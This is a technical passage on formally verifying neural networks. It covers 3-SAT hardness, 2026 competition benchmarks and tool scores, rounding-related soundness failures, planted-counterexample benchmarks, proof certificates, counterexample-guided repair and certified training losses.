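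To prove that a problem is this hard, it's enough to show that it can encode another NP-complete problem, usually 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all the clauses. A network with one hidden layer can encode any such formula.

Give the network one input per variable, between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the clause "p or not q or r", add the neuron

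ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r) = ReLU(q − p − r).

The neuron for the clause "p or not q or r" returns 1 if p and r are false and q is true, the only combination that violates the clause, and 0 for every other combination of true and false. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 exactly when every clause holds.

One gap remains. The inputs could take values such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. For each variable p, two more neurons compute

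ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1),

which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive everywhere in between. Let the second output be the sum of these terms. Now ask a verifier for an input whose first output is at least 1 and whose second output is at most 0. "Sat" means that the formula has a solution, and the counterexample spells it out. "Unsat" means that it has none. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

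The annual competition has a benchmark of this kind, with formulas of up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues describe its networks as having one neuron per clause and two per variable, the same number as the construction above. Four tools answered all 100 questions in 2026. Two others found a solution to each of the 50 solvable formulas but couldn't prove that any of the 50 unsolvable ones had no solution. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and problems of moderate size are often manageable.

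The encoding also needs many inputs, one for each variable. With few inputs, most combinations of neuron states can't occur. With two inputs, for example, 300 ReLUs in a single hidden layer divide the input plane along 300 lines into at most 45,151 regions, and the network is linear within each region. This is a large part of why networks with a handful of inputs are much easier to verify.

The time that exact verification must take in the worst case is less certain than it seemed until recently. It is still unknown whether NP-complete problems can be solved in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size (the P versus NP question). The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, was that 3-SAT with n variables takes time proportional to at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, a result that Fortnow and Gasarch (2026)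 called that week's big news on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation, with a version of the proof in the proof assistant Lean. Arguments that used the hypothesis to show that exact verification must take exponential time therefore no longer hold. The NP-completeness result still holds because it never depended on the hypothesis.

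OpenAI's algorithm won't make any verifier run faster. Aaronson (2026) puts its running time at roughly exp(n/√log n), and √log n grows extremely slowly. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The encoding above also turns 3-SAT problems into verification problems, not the reverse, so a better algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't automatically give a better verifier.

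### The 2026 competition

In the 2026 competition, the main track had 3,373 questions in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first with 3,164 correct answers, or 94%. The AI-written Vibecheck was second with 3,108, and PyRAT was third with 2,679.

One of the organisers, Konstantin Kaulen, entered a deliberately minimal program, SuperSimple. It searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up rather than splitting if neither proves the property. It ran without a GPU, unlike the leading tools, and still answered 1,551 questions correctly. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. A basic search was enough for most of the false properties in the competition, and the more elaborate methods helped mainly with the true ones.

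The totals say little about scale, because the benchmarks differ so much. This selection uses the figures that Ladner and colleagues give:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 823 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
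| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 35 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Nearly a third of the questions concern the sentence classifiers, which have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without those questions, α,β-CROWN's share falls only from 94% to 91%, but SuperSimple's falls from 46% to 32%. The competition's official ranking avoids this distortion by giving every benchmark equal weight.

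The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network, yet failed on more than a third of the questions about vision transformers some two thousand times smaller. A large network takes more memory and more time per bound, but the number of cases depends on how many neurons are unstable, which depends on the size of the input region and how the network was trained. The Relusplitter benchmark uses networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

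The VGG-16 questions range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel changes, most neurons probably keep the same state throughout the region, so the verifier has far fewer neurons to split. Verifiers also had about 20 minutes per question on average, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers. The 18 questions, about randomly chosen pictures and pixels, show that current tools can load a network of this size and prove something about it, but not that they could certify its behaviour on ordinary photographs in general.

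Transformers are harder for a different reason. A ReLU network only adds up weighted values and sets negative results to zero. A transformer also multiplies computed values by one another and passes them through functions such as the exponential, so a verifier must enclose curved surfaces between flat ones. The α,β-CROWN team, which built this benchmark, made it easier by using only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and by replacing one of the transformer's standard components with a simpler one. These networks classify about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly and are far smaller than the image models people use, let alone language models.

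Networks with few inputs are easier to verify, whatever their size. The lattice networks have only two inputs but up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, and five tools answered all 32 questions about them. By contrast, of the 209 questions that α,β-CROWN left unanswered, 200 were about whether an image classifier gives the same answer when many pixels change slightly.

### Filtering and tuning

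Benchmark designers also determine the difficulty by choosing the questions. For the vision transformers, they discarded every picture for which a gradient search with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and every picture for which a CROWN-like method easily found a proof. The 123 proofs therefore cover 62% of the difficult pictures that remained. The share of all pictures on which these networks are provably robust could be higher or lower, depending on how many the designers discarded for each reason.

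The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude only the pictures that plain CROWN could prove. SuperSimple proved nothing on either benchmark, largely because this filter had removed the cases that suit such a simple method. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple answered 149 of 150 questions. Its overall score of 46% mostly reflects the mix of benchmarks, and a different mix could easily have produced 20% or 80%.

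Removing pictures with known counterexamples also makes incorrect proofs harder to detect. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. If some of those properties are false, the benchmark is unlikely to reveal it.

The scores are better than an outsider would get, because the teams tune their tools. They choose their own settings, and some choose a different method for each benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues note that in 2025 the teams had to fix their settings before the final test sets became public, which prevents tuning to individual questions. Teams can still tune to the networks, many of which return every year. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track. Those benchmarks favour the kind of problem that α,β-CROWN handles well, but there is no sign that this decided the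 result, since Vibecheck came close to α,β-CROWN's score on most of the seven.

NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings everywhere, so its 2,637 correct answers give some idea of how much tuning helps. SuperSimple is meant to estimate what a non-expert can achieve without special hardware. An engineer using these tools on a new network can probably expect a result between those two and the winner's 94%, and closer to 94% if the network has few inputs.

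### Using several processors

Each competition tool runs on one machine with at most one GPU, and memory often limits the size of the network it can verify. α,β-CROWN has to hold the weights, the coefficients of its linear bounds and the adjustable slopes in memory at the same time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two methods from large-model training for splitting this memory load between two GPUs.

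In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores half of every weight matrix and does half of the calculation. On a network with one very wide hidden layer, this cut the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 gigabytes to 13.5. But CROWN also needs bounds for the neurons between the input and the output, and computing them properly would require constant communication between the GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for these neurons instead. The final bounds stayed valid but became looser with depth. On networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, they differed from the single-GPU bounds by up to about 6 with four layers and by more than 700 with six, which makes the six-layer bounds unlikely to prove anything.

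The alternative, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of every matrix, fetches the other half just before computing that layer, and deletes it afterwards. Both GPUs do the full calculation, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. On wide networks, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%.

With branch and bound, even that saving disappeared. Every subproblem in a batch needs its own set of slopes, one for each unstable neuron and each output condition. The slopes for a batch of 4,096 subproblems took up about 1.5 gigabytes in a network with only 1.5 megabytes of weights. Dividing the weights among the GPUs saved no measurable memory, and communication between the GPUs added about 4 megabytes.

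For hard properties, the number of cases is a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. As a next step, Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing the slopes between GPUs or giving each GPU its own part of the search tree. Either would let a verifier work through more cases at a time, but each additional unstable neuron can still double the number of cases, so doubling the number of processors may let the verifier split only one more neuron in the same time.

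## When a "verified" verdict is wrong

A verifier can correctly prove that the small network y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) never outputs more than 0.5, yet a computer running the network can return a larger value. This is because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round. Verifiers are also large programs, and ordinary bugs have caused some of them to report proofs of false properties.

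### Rounding

The 64-bit number format known as double precision keeps 53 binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are 2⁻⁵³ apart (about 10⁻¹⁶), and between 1 and 2 they are twice as far apart. Take x = 0.5 + 3·2⁻⁵³, which the computer can store exactly. The sum x + 0.5 should be 1 + 3·2⁻⁵³, but that lies halfway between two storable numbers. The standard rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is zero, here 1 + 4·2⁻⁵³. Both ReLUs receive positive values and leave them alone, so the network returns

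(1 + 4·2⁻⁵³) − (0.5 + 3·2⁻⁵³) = 0.5 + 2⁻⁵³.

This violates y ≤ 0.5. An error this small would not violate the looser limit used earlier, y ≤ 0.6, because the margin there is 0.1, about 900 trillion times the error. A large margin protects a network, provided someone has worked out how large its rounding errors can get.

Verifiers round too, so careful developers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The bounds then always contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call such a verifier theoretically sound in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). They call it practically sound if its bounds also contain whatever the deployed network returns, and they prove that theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee this.

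Their proof relies on the fact that the result of a rounded sum depends on the order of the additions. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, so

(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³, but 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) = 2⁵³ + 2.

A verifier that computes 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 by adding the two ones first gets an interval containing only 2⁵³ + 2, with no rounding. If the deployed network instead adds the ones to 2⁵³ one at a time, rounding makes it return 2⁵³, which is outside the interval.

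Interval bounds do hold for the deployed network if the verifier follows the same order of operations at the same precision. But that order is hard to know because it depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. There is also no obvious worst-case order to check. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest, for instance, doesn't always give the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard.

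### Networks built to exploit rounding

Szász and colleagues showed that the difference can matter by hiding switches in a classifier of handwritten digits. One kind of switch is a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic the 1 is lost and the neuron returns 0, while in 64-bit arithmetic it returns 1. Depending on this value, other neurons shift the network's scores by one place, so that the score for one digit counts towards the next. With the switch set to act in 32-bit arithmetic, the network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at 64 bits and 0.11% at 32 bits.

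Three other networks had switches that responded to the order of additions. One of them, run in the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, got 0.11% of the images right when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. In another library, Flux, the same network worked properly on the main processor but failed on the graphics processor, again when it processed images one at a time.

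Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should have certified none of them. All eight missed the precision switch, and one, MIPVerify, certified 97 of the 100 images on a network that gets nearly everything wrong in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight caught the easiest order switch but missed the hardest, which adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it. Added from left to right, the sum is 512, and it drops to 0 only if the huge number comes at or near the start.

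These networks were purpose-built, and none of the eight combinations of hardware, library and batch size in the study triggered the hardest switch. The switches also need enormous weights, which an inspector would notice, although Szász and colleagues suggest that an attacker could spread them over several layers. The experiment is most worrying when a network's supplier has a reason to deceive whoever certifies it. An honest developer faces a smaller risk, mainly from properties that hold only by a tiny margin.

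### Verifying the program that runs

One response is to verify the program instead of the mathematical function. Once a network is written in C, the code largely determines the precision and order of operations, and general software verifiers can reason about its rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 tasks with known answers, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

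Some of the tasks involve properties that are false only because of rounding. The function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger input. A proof that a network containing this function is monotonic could be wrong for the same reason.

With 15 minutes per task, the average tool answered only 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. The tools did best on single layers and worst on whole networks. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. In one group of 108 tasks on networks with 4 to 24 neurons per layer, ESBMC solved 16, most of them on the networks with four. Of the 225 wrong answers from all the tools, 215 were false alarms. The other ten were the dangerous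 kind, "proofs" of properties that were false.

ESBMC's 2023 version gave 295 wrong answers because of an error that its developers, some of whom wrote this study, noticed only after publishing an earlier set of such tasks. The 2025 version solved 231 tasks but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved only 114 but got none wrong.

The study also gives a rough idea of how often rounding matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. Manino and colleagues translated some small competition networks into C and replayed the known counterexamples. For 206 of the 208 false properties, at least one counterexample still worked. This result is reassuring about counterexamples but is weaker evidence about proofs, because the team could not check the "holds" verdicts on those networks and had to assume they were correct.

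### Planting errors to catch verifiers

A false proof is hard to notice because exposing it requires a counterexample that nobody has found. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) got around this in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to have counterexamples in places known only to the team.

For each planted counterexample, they took a random input and moved every coordinate up or down at random by at least 98% of the perturbation radius. This puts the point close to a corner of the permitted region, and a region with 75 inputs has 2⁷⁵ corners. They then trained the network towards two conflicting goals. The wrong class had to score highest at the planted point, but only by about 0.01, because larger margins made the point easier to find. The right class had to score highest at every other point that a gradient search reached. Training on new attacks kept undoing what the network had learned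 from old ones, so they reused the attacks from the last 300 rounds.

Afterwards they searched each region again with much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every case in which an attack succeeded. Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 small networks, 206 remained. The benchmark also contains questions with no planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume that every property is false.

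Three of the four verifiers they tested reported false proofs:

- α,β-CROWN, in the version entered in the 2024 competition, "proved" seven or ten false properties, depending on its settings;
- NeuralSAT "proved" four or ten;
- the 2023 version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, "proved" 29.

They found no false proofs from PyRAT or from Marabou's 2024 version, which couldn't handle the transformers that had caused most of the trouble.

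The α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT errors had the same cause. Some image networks contain average-pooling layers, which slide a small window across the image and average the values inside it at each position. Both tools calculate bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, whose code treated the window as always moving by its own width. When the window moved by a different step, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Nobody has established what went wrong in Marabou, although its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

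The shared bug weakens the common argument that a verdict can be trusted when several tools agree on it. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT search in different ways, but both were wrong because they shared a component. Passing SoundnessBench is also limited evidence that a tool is sound, because on most of the planted questions the tools neither reported a proof nor found a counterexample. A tool that runs out of time gives no verdict for the benchmark to check.

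### Counterexamples that fail on another machine

Checking a counterexample takes a single run of the network, but in 2025 the competition's organisers found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Kaulen and colleagues attributed this to rounding and published two sets of results, one requiring an exact violation and one allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

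The tolerance led the organisers to accept more counterexamples, which raised the number of incorrect results from 62 to 495. An accepted counterexample counts as an error for every tool that reported a proof of that property. Each affected tool's count of proved properties therefore fell by exactly the number of errors it gained. NNV went from no errors to 19, although its answers had not changed.

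Some of those proofs may well have been correct. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a property that holds under the exact constraints may fail when they are loosened. The 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run that input through the network on an ordinary processor, using a fixed version of the software. The tool that found the counterexample earns full points if the output violates the property or comes within 10⁻⁴ of doing so, but the counterexample counts against tools that reported a proof only if the violation is exact.

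This settles disputes but doesn't establish which answer is true. Suppose the competition asked whether y ≤ 0.5 holds for the example network and ran the network in double precision. The input 0.5 + 3·2⁻⁵³ would pass as a counterexample, and a tool that had correctly proved the property in exact arithmetic would lose 150 points, when a correct answer earns only 10. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline cases remain.

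Eight of the 13 tools had incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the main track in 2026:

| Tool | Correct answers | Incorrect, or counterexample missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

The last column combines false proofs with counterexamples that were wrong, garbled or absent. Only false proofs would lead someone to trust an unsafe network. Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. This probably explains most of Agate's 955, since the organisers accepted none of its counterexamples. NeuralSAT's count rose from five in 2025 to 94, but both competition reports list the same version of its code, so the rise may come more from new questions and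 stricter checks than from new bugs.

A low error count can also make a tool look more reliable than it is. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near them for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if none of those outputs violates it. It never attempts a proof, and its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. The organisers still credited it with 204 proved properties in 2026 and recorded only two errors, because they can detect an error only when another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance.

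### What Vibecheck's record establishes

Vibecheck came second and has no incorrect results listed. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It combines known methods with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new". Both also worked on nnenum, an older verifier with 58 incorrect or missing results in the table.

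Vibecheck's 3,108 correct answers consist of 1,161 counterexamples and 1,947 proofs. The organisers checked each counterexample, so accepting them doesn't require trusting Vibecheck's code. For most of the proofs, though, the record shows only that nobody produced a valid counterexample. This is decent evidence where many tools searched hard or proved the same property independently, but weak evidence on the hardest questions, where few other tools reach any verdict.

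Some benchmarks test correctness more directly. The organisers know the answers to the 3-SAT questions, and the main track included 60 questions modelled on SoundnessBench, some with hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck entered both benchmarks with no recorded errors, so it is unlikely to have a crude bug in the operations they use, such as ReLUs and convolutions. But neither benchmark covers every layer type a verifier has to support, and bugs like the pooling one in auto_LiRPA appear only when somebody tries an unusual layer. Developers can also fix the mistakes they see on networks that are reused every year, which leaves mistakes that appear only on other networks.

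Verifiers written by people, such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou, have also reported false proofs. The record suggests that an AI-written verifier can be about as dependable as the best other verifiers on familiar problems, but it doesn't justify relying on Vibecheck for a new aircraft controller without further checking its proofs.

### Proofs that another program can check

Such a check is possible if the verifier outputs evidence for its verdict. For "sat", the counterexample is that evidence. For "unsat", the verifier has to produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check step by step.

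The example network with the limit y ≤ 0.6 shows what a certificate contains. As before, g is the first ReLU and h the second. The certificate lists the cases into which the verifier split the problem, and gives a reason why each is impossible. In the case where g is on and h is off, a counterexample would have to satisfy all of these constraints:

- y − g + h = 0, the definition of the output;
- g − x = 0.5, because g is on;
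- h = 0 and x ≤ 0, because h is off;
- −y ≤ −0.6, because the property is violated.

Adding the constraints, but subtracting h = 0, cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. The certificate for this case is the list of multipliers (1, 1, −1, 1, 1). The Farkas lemma guarantees that such a list exists whenever a set of linear constraints like these has no solution. Finding the multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes a few additions. The checker also has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, for example that "h on" and "h off" both appear.

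Marabou can produce certificates of this kind, but its original checker is a C++ program that rounds numbers and could have bugs. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in proof assistant. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved within Imandra that whenever it accepts a certificate, the constraints have no solution. A user then needs to trust Imandra and a short program, but not Marabou.

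The Imandra proof checker is much slower than the C++ one. On two sets of problems, Marabou took 5.4 and 5.6 seconds on average to find a proof. The C++ checker checked it in at most 0.03 seconds, and the Imandra checker took about 25 and 27 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness to the exact arithmetic and data structures chosen to make the Imandra checker easy to verify, and expect that better ones would speed it up. Half a minute per proof would be acceptable in most safety work.

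Coverage is the bigger limitation. The networks tested had 137 and 32 ReLUs, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network. The checker accepted all 456 certificates it was given, but the test left out any larger than 5 megabytes. To get certificates the checker could handle, the team had to switch off some of the shortcuts Marabou needs for larger problems. The method extends fairly easily to other functions made of straight pieces, but Marabou doesn't yet produce certificates for curved ones, such as those in transformers.

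Marabou didn't enter the 2026 competition. The competition doesn't require certificates, though Ladner and colleagues list requiring them as a longer-term goal. If Vibecheck supplied certificates that a verified checker accepted, it wouldn't matter for those proofs that an AI system had written Vibecheck, or whether anyone had read its code.

Even a verified checker relies on assumptions it doesn't check. The Imandra checker starts from Marabou's list of equations, bounds and ReLUs, so it can't detect a mistake in translating the network into that list, or a specification that states the wrong property. It also uses exact arithmetic, so its result applies to the network computed without rounding. A certificate for y ≤ 0.5 would pass every check, but the example network would still return 0.5 + 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. To rule that out, the certificate would have to account for every rounding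 step in the order the hardware performs them.

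## Training a network to satisfy a specification

When a verifier finds a counterexample, engineers can retrain the network on it and run the verifier again. They can also build the specification into training from the start, which makes the finished network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

### Retraining on counterexamples

The basic loop is to train a network, run a verifier, add any counterexamples to the training data with their correct outputs, and repeat until the verifier finds none. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) analyses a strict version of this loop. In each round, training optimises the weights for the task, subject to the network meeting the output condition at every counterexample found so far. The verifier then searches for the input that violates the specification most.

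This loop can run forever even for a model with one adjustable number, θ. The model returns θ − x, and the specification requires a result of at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1. Training should also keep θ as close to 0 as possible, so the right answer is θ = 1. But if the loop starts from θ = 0 and uses the worst counterexample, x = 1, adding it raises θ to 1 and the loop ends after one repair.

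Most verifiers, however, stop at the first counterexample they find. Suppose the verifier returns 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3, and so on, approaching 1/2. Each is a genuine counterexample, and θ rises just enough to fix each one, but it never gets past 1/2.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for linear models and single ReLU neurons if the verifier always returns the worst counterexample. In these cases, some corner of the input region is always a worst input, and the region has a finite number of corners. In a larger network, the worst input can lie anywhere in the region and can move whenever the weights change. Boetius and colleagues also construct a small network with an unbounded input range on which the loop never ends. For ordinary networks with bounded inputs, such as ACAS Xu, they could not determine whether the loop always ends.

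The theoretical problem barely appeared in the experiments. On ACAS Xu and a network that classifies handwritten digits, repair was usually faster when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample than when it searched for the worst one. Stopping early took more rounds, but each round was shorter.

A loop can also fail because no weights satisfy the specification. Boetius and colleagues repaired simple linear models from a database index, for which they could calculate the best repair directly. At the stricter of two error limits, this succeeded for 72% of the models, so the other 28% had no solution. An existing counterexample-guided tool succeeded for only 58%, so it also failed on some models that could be repaired. An engineer watching such a loop can't easily tell these two failures apart.

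Counterexamples can also reveal mistakes in the specification. Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recognise malicious internet traffic in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*. They wrote rules in Vehicle describing attacks and normal connections, and used an attack algorithm to generate extra training examples that fitted the rules. In their first experiment, on a simple kind of network scan, the verifier could not prove any of the properties before this extra training.

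Some of the counterexamples described traffic with impossible packet sizes or timings. For these, a person rewrote the specification instead of retraining the network. Some specifications needed more than 40 such corrections. This is sensible as long as the counterexample really is impossible, but a hurried engineer could use the same step to exclude an inconvenient counterexample that could actually occur.

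The repeated checks limit the size of the network. Finding each counterexample took about 30 seconds on a network with 44,000 parameters. Flood and colleagues therefore developed the specifications on that network and then trained larger networks to satisfy one of the specifications. All of these passed, but the check took 41 seconds on the smallest network and about five and a half hours on the largest, which had 2.8 million parameters.

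### The worst-case loss

Certified training needs no verifier in the loop. Ordinary training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is on a training example. To train for local robustness, one would replace it with the worst-case loss

L*(x, c) = the maximum of L(f(x′), c) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where c is the correct class. Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as verification, and training would have to do it for every image many times over. Researchers use estimates from below and above instead.

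Adversarial training estimates the worst-case loss L* from below. It uses an attack, projected gradient descent, to search for an input x′ near x with a high loss, then trains the network on whatever the attack finds. Since the attack may miss the worst input, the adversarial loss L_adv can be lower than L* but never higher.

The estimate from above comes from the same interval bounds that verifiers use, which training can compute as a centre and a radius for each layer:

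new centre = W × centre + b, new radius = |W| × radius,

where |W| contains the weights with their minus signs removed. At the output, the method assumes that the correct class gets its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. The loss for these scores is the verified loss, L_ver, and it is never lower than L*.

The network from the earlier sections, y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, can serve as an example. Let y be the score of a wrong class, and let the right class always score 0.6. A standard loss for two classes is ln(1 + e^(y − 0.6)), which grows as the wrong class catches up:

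- An attack that gets stuck at x = −0.8, where y = 0, gives an adversarial loss of 0.44.
- The true maximum, y = 0.5, gives a worst-case loss of 0.64.
- The interval bound, y ≤ 1.5, gives a verified loss of 1.24.

Training on L_adv alone tends to produce networks that resist attacks but that nobody can verify. Training on L_ver alone makes verification easy, but the loss punishes the network for violations that can't happen. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed MTL-IBP, which simply mixes the two:

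L = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_ver, with α between 0 and 1.

In the example, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.84, and an α of about 0.26 would reproduce the worst-case loss exactly. De Palma and colleagues tested whether the α that most closely matches the worst-case loss also produces the best network. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and estimated the worst-case loss with a long branch-and-bound run. The best networks came from losses above this estimate at ε = 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The best α ranged from below 0.01 at the smaller radius to around 0.5 at the larger.

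The mixed loss can be lower than L*, so a low value does not prove that the network satisfies the specification. A verifier still has to check the network after training.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training with intervals can give better results than training with CROWN, even though CROWN's bounds are usually much tighter. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with several kinds of bound. Certified accuracy (the share of test images classified correctly and proved robust) was 86.8% with intervals and 70.2% with CROWN.

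Part of the explanation is that training changes the network to suit the bound. The function in the example can also be written as

y = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5)).

This version returns the same output for every x, but its interval bound is exactly 0.5, because it no longer subtracts two values that rise together. Interval training favours weights like these, for which interval bounds are tight.

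CROWN's bounds are also poorly suited to gradient-based training because they can jump. For an unstable neuron, CROWN uses a lower line with slope 0 if the neuron's input range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and slope 1 otherwise. In the original network, the input to ReLU(x) ranges from −1 to 1, so the slope is 0 and CROWN bounds y by 1.5. If training adds 0.001 to that neuron's bias, the slope switches to 1, the bound drops to 0.999, and the loss falls from 1.24 to 0.91. The interval bound stays at 1.5. Training follows the local slope of the loss, which does not reflect such a jump.

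Jovanović and colleagues identify a second problem, which they call sensitivity, in which some tight bounds depend on the weights in such a complicated way that the loss becomes very uneven. They also prove that a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with a strictly tighter bound, so the problem comes from combining tight bounds with gradient descent. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes smoothing the loss so that training can use tighter bounds. Intervals are still at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

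### Turning a logical property into a loss

Certified training is mostly limited to local robustness. For other properties, researchers can translate the specification into a loss, a technique called differentiable logic. In a common version, the requirement a ≤ b becomes the penalty max(0, a − b), which is zero when the requirement holds and grows with the size of the violation. When requirements are joined by "and", their penalties are added; when they are joined by "or", the combined penalty is the minimum or product. Training then reduces this penalty along with the ordinary loss.

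Cordeiro and colleagues call this the weakest form of property-based training. Its biggest weakness is that it no longer guarantees the property for all inputs. A program can calculate the penalty only at particular inputs, usually ones that an attack has found, and a penalty of zero there doesn't show that the property holds at the rest. Using interval bounds would restore the guarantee. In the example, the penalty for y ≤ 0.6 would be 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, and reducing it to zero would prove the property. But loose bounds would again be a problem for training.

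The translation also turns a yes-or-no condition into a numerical penalty, which depends on choices that have no logical meaning. ACAS Xu property 3 requires at least one of the other four advisories to score lower than "clear of conflict". If the translation replaces "or" with a minimum, training lowers whichever of the four scores is already lowest, even if that advisory turns the aircraft the wrong way. If "clear of conflict" ties with another advisory for the lowest score, the penalty is zero but the property is still false, because the translation treats "less than" and "at most" alike.

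The size of a penalty also depends on the units used. Violating ACAS Xu property 1 produces a penalty 374 times larger in the original units than on the network's scale, so using the original units would give the property far more weight in training unless someone adjusted for the difference. Stating a requirement twice also doubles its penalty, even though the specification's meaning stays the same.

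Cordeiro and colleagues report that, even for robustness, the training objective sometimes differs from the property checked afterwards. One version limits how much the network's scores may change, while another requires only that the highest-scoring class stay the same. A network trained for one may fail a check of the other. Vehicle reduces this risk by generating both the loss and the verifier's queries from a single specification.

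### What provable robustness costs

Konstantin Kaulen, who entered SuperSimple in the 2026 competition, also contributed a benchmark of image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues give the results for CNN-7, the seven-layer network that most research on certified training uses. For comparison, *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) includes the same architecture trained in the ordinary way and with adversarial training. TinyImageNet, the harder of the two datasets, has 200 classes.

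| Dataset and radius | Ordinary training: accuracy | Adversarial training: accuracy | MTL-IBP: accuracy | MTL-IBP: certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 41.21% | 27.81% |

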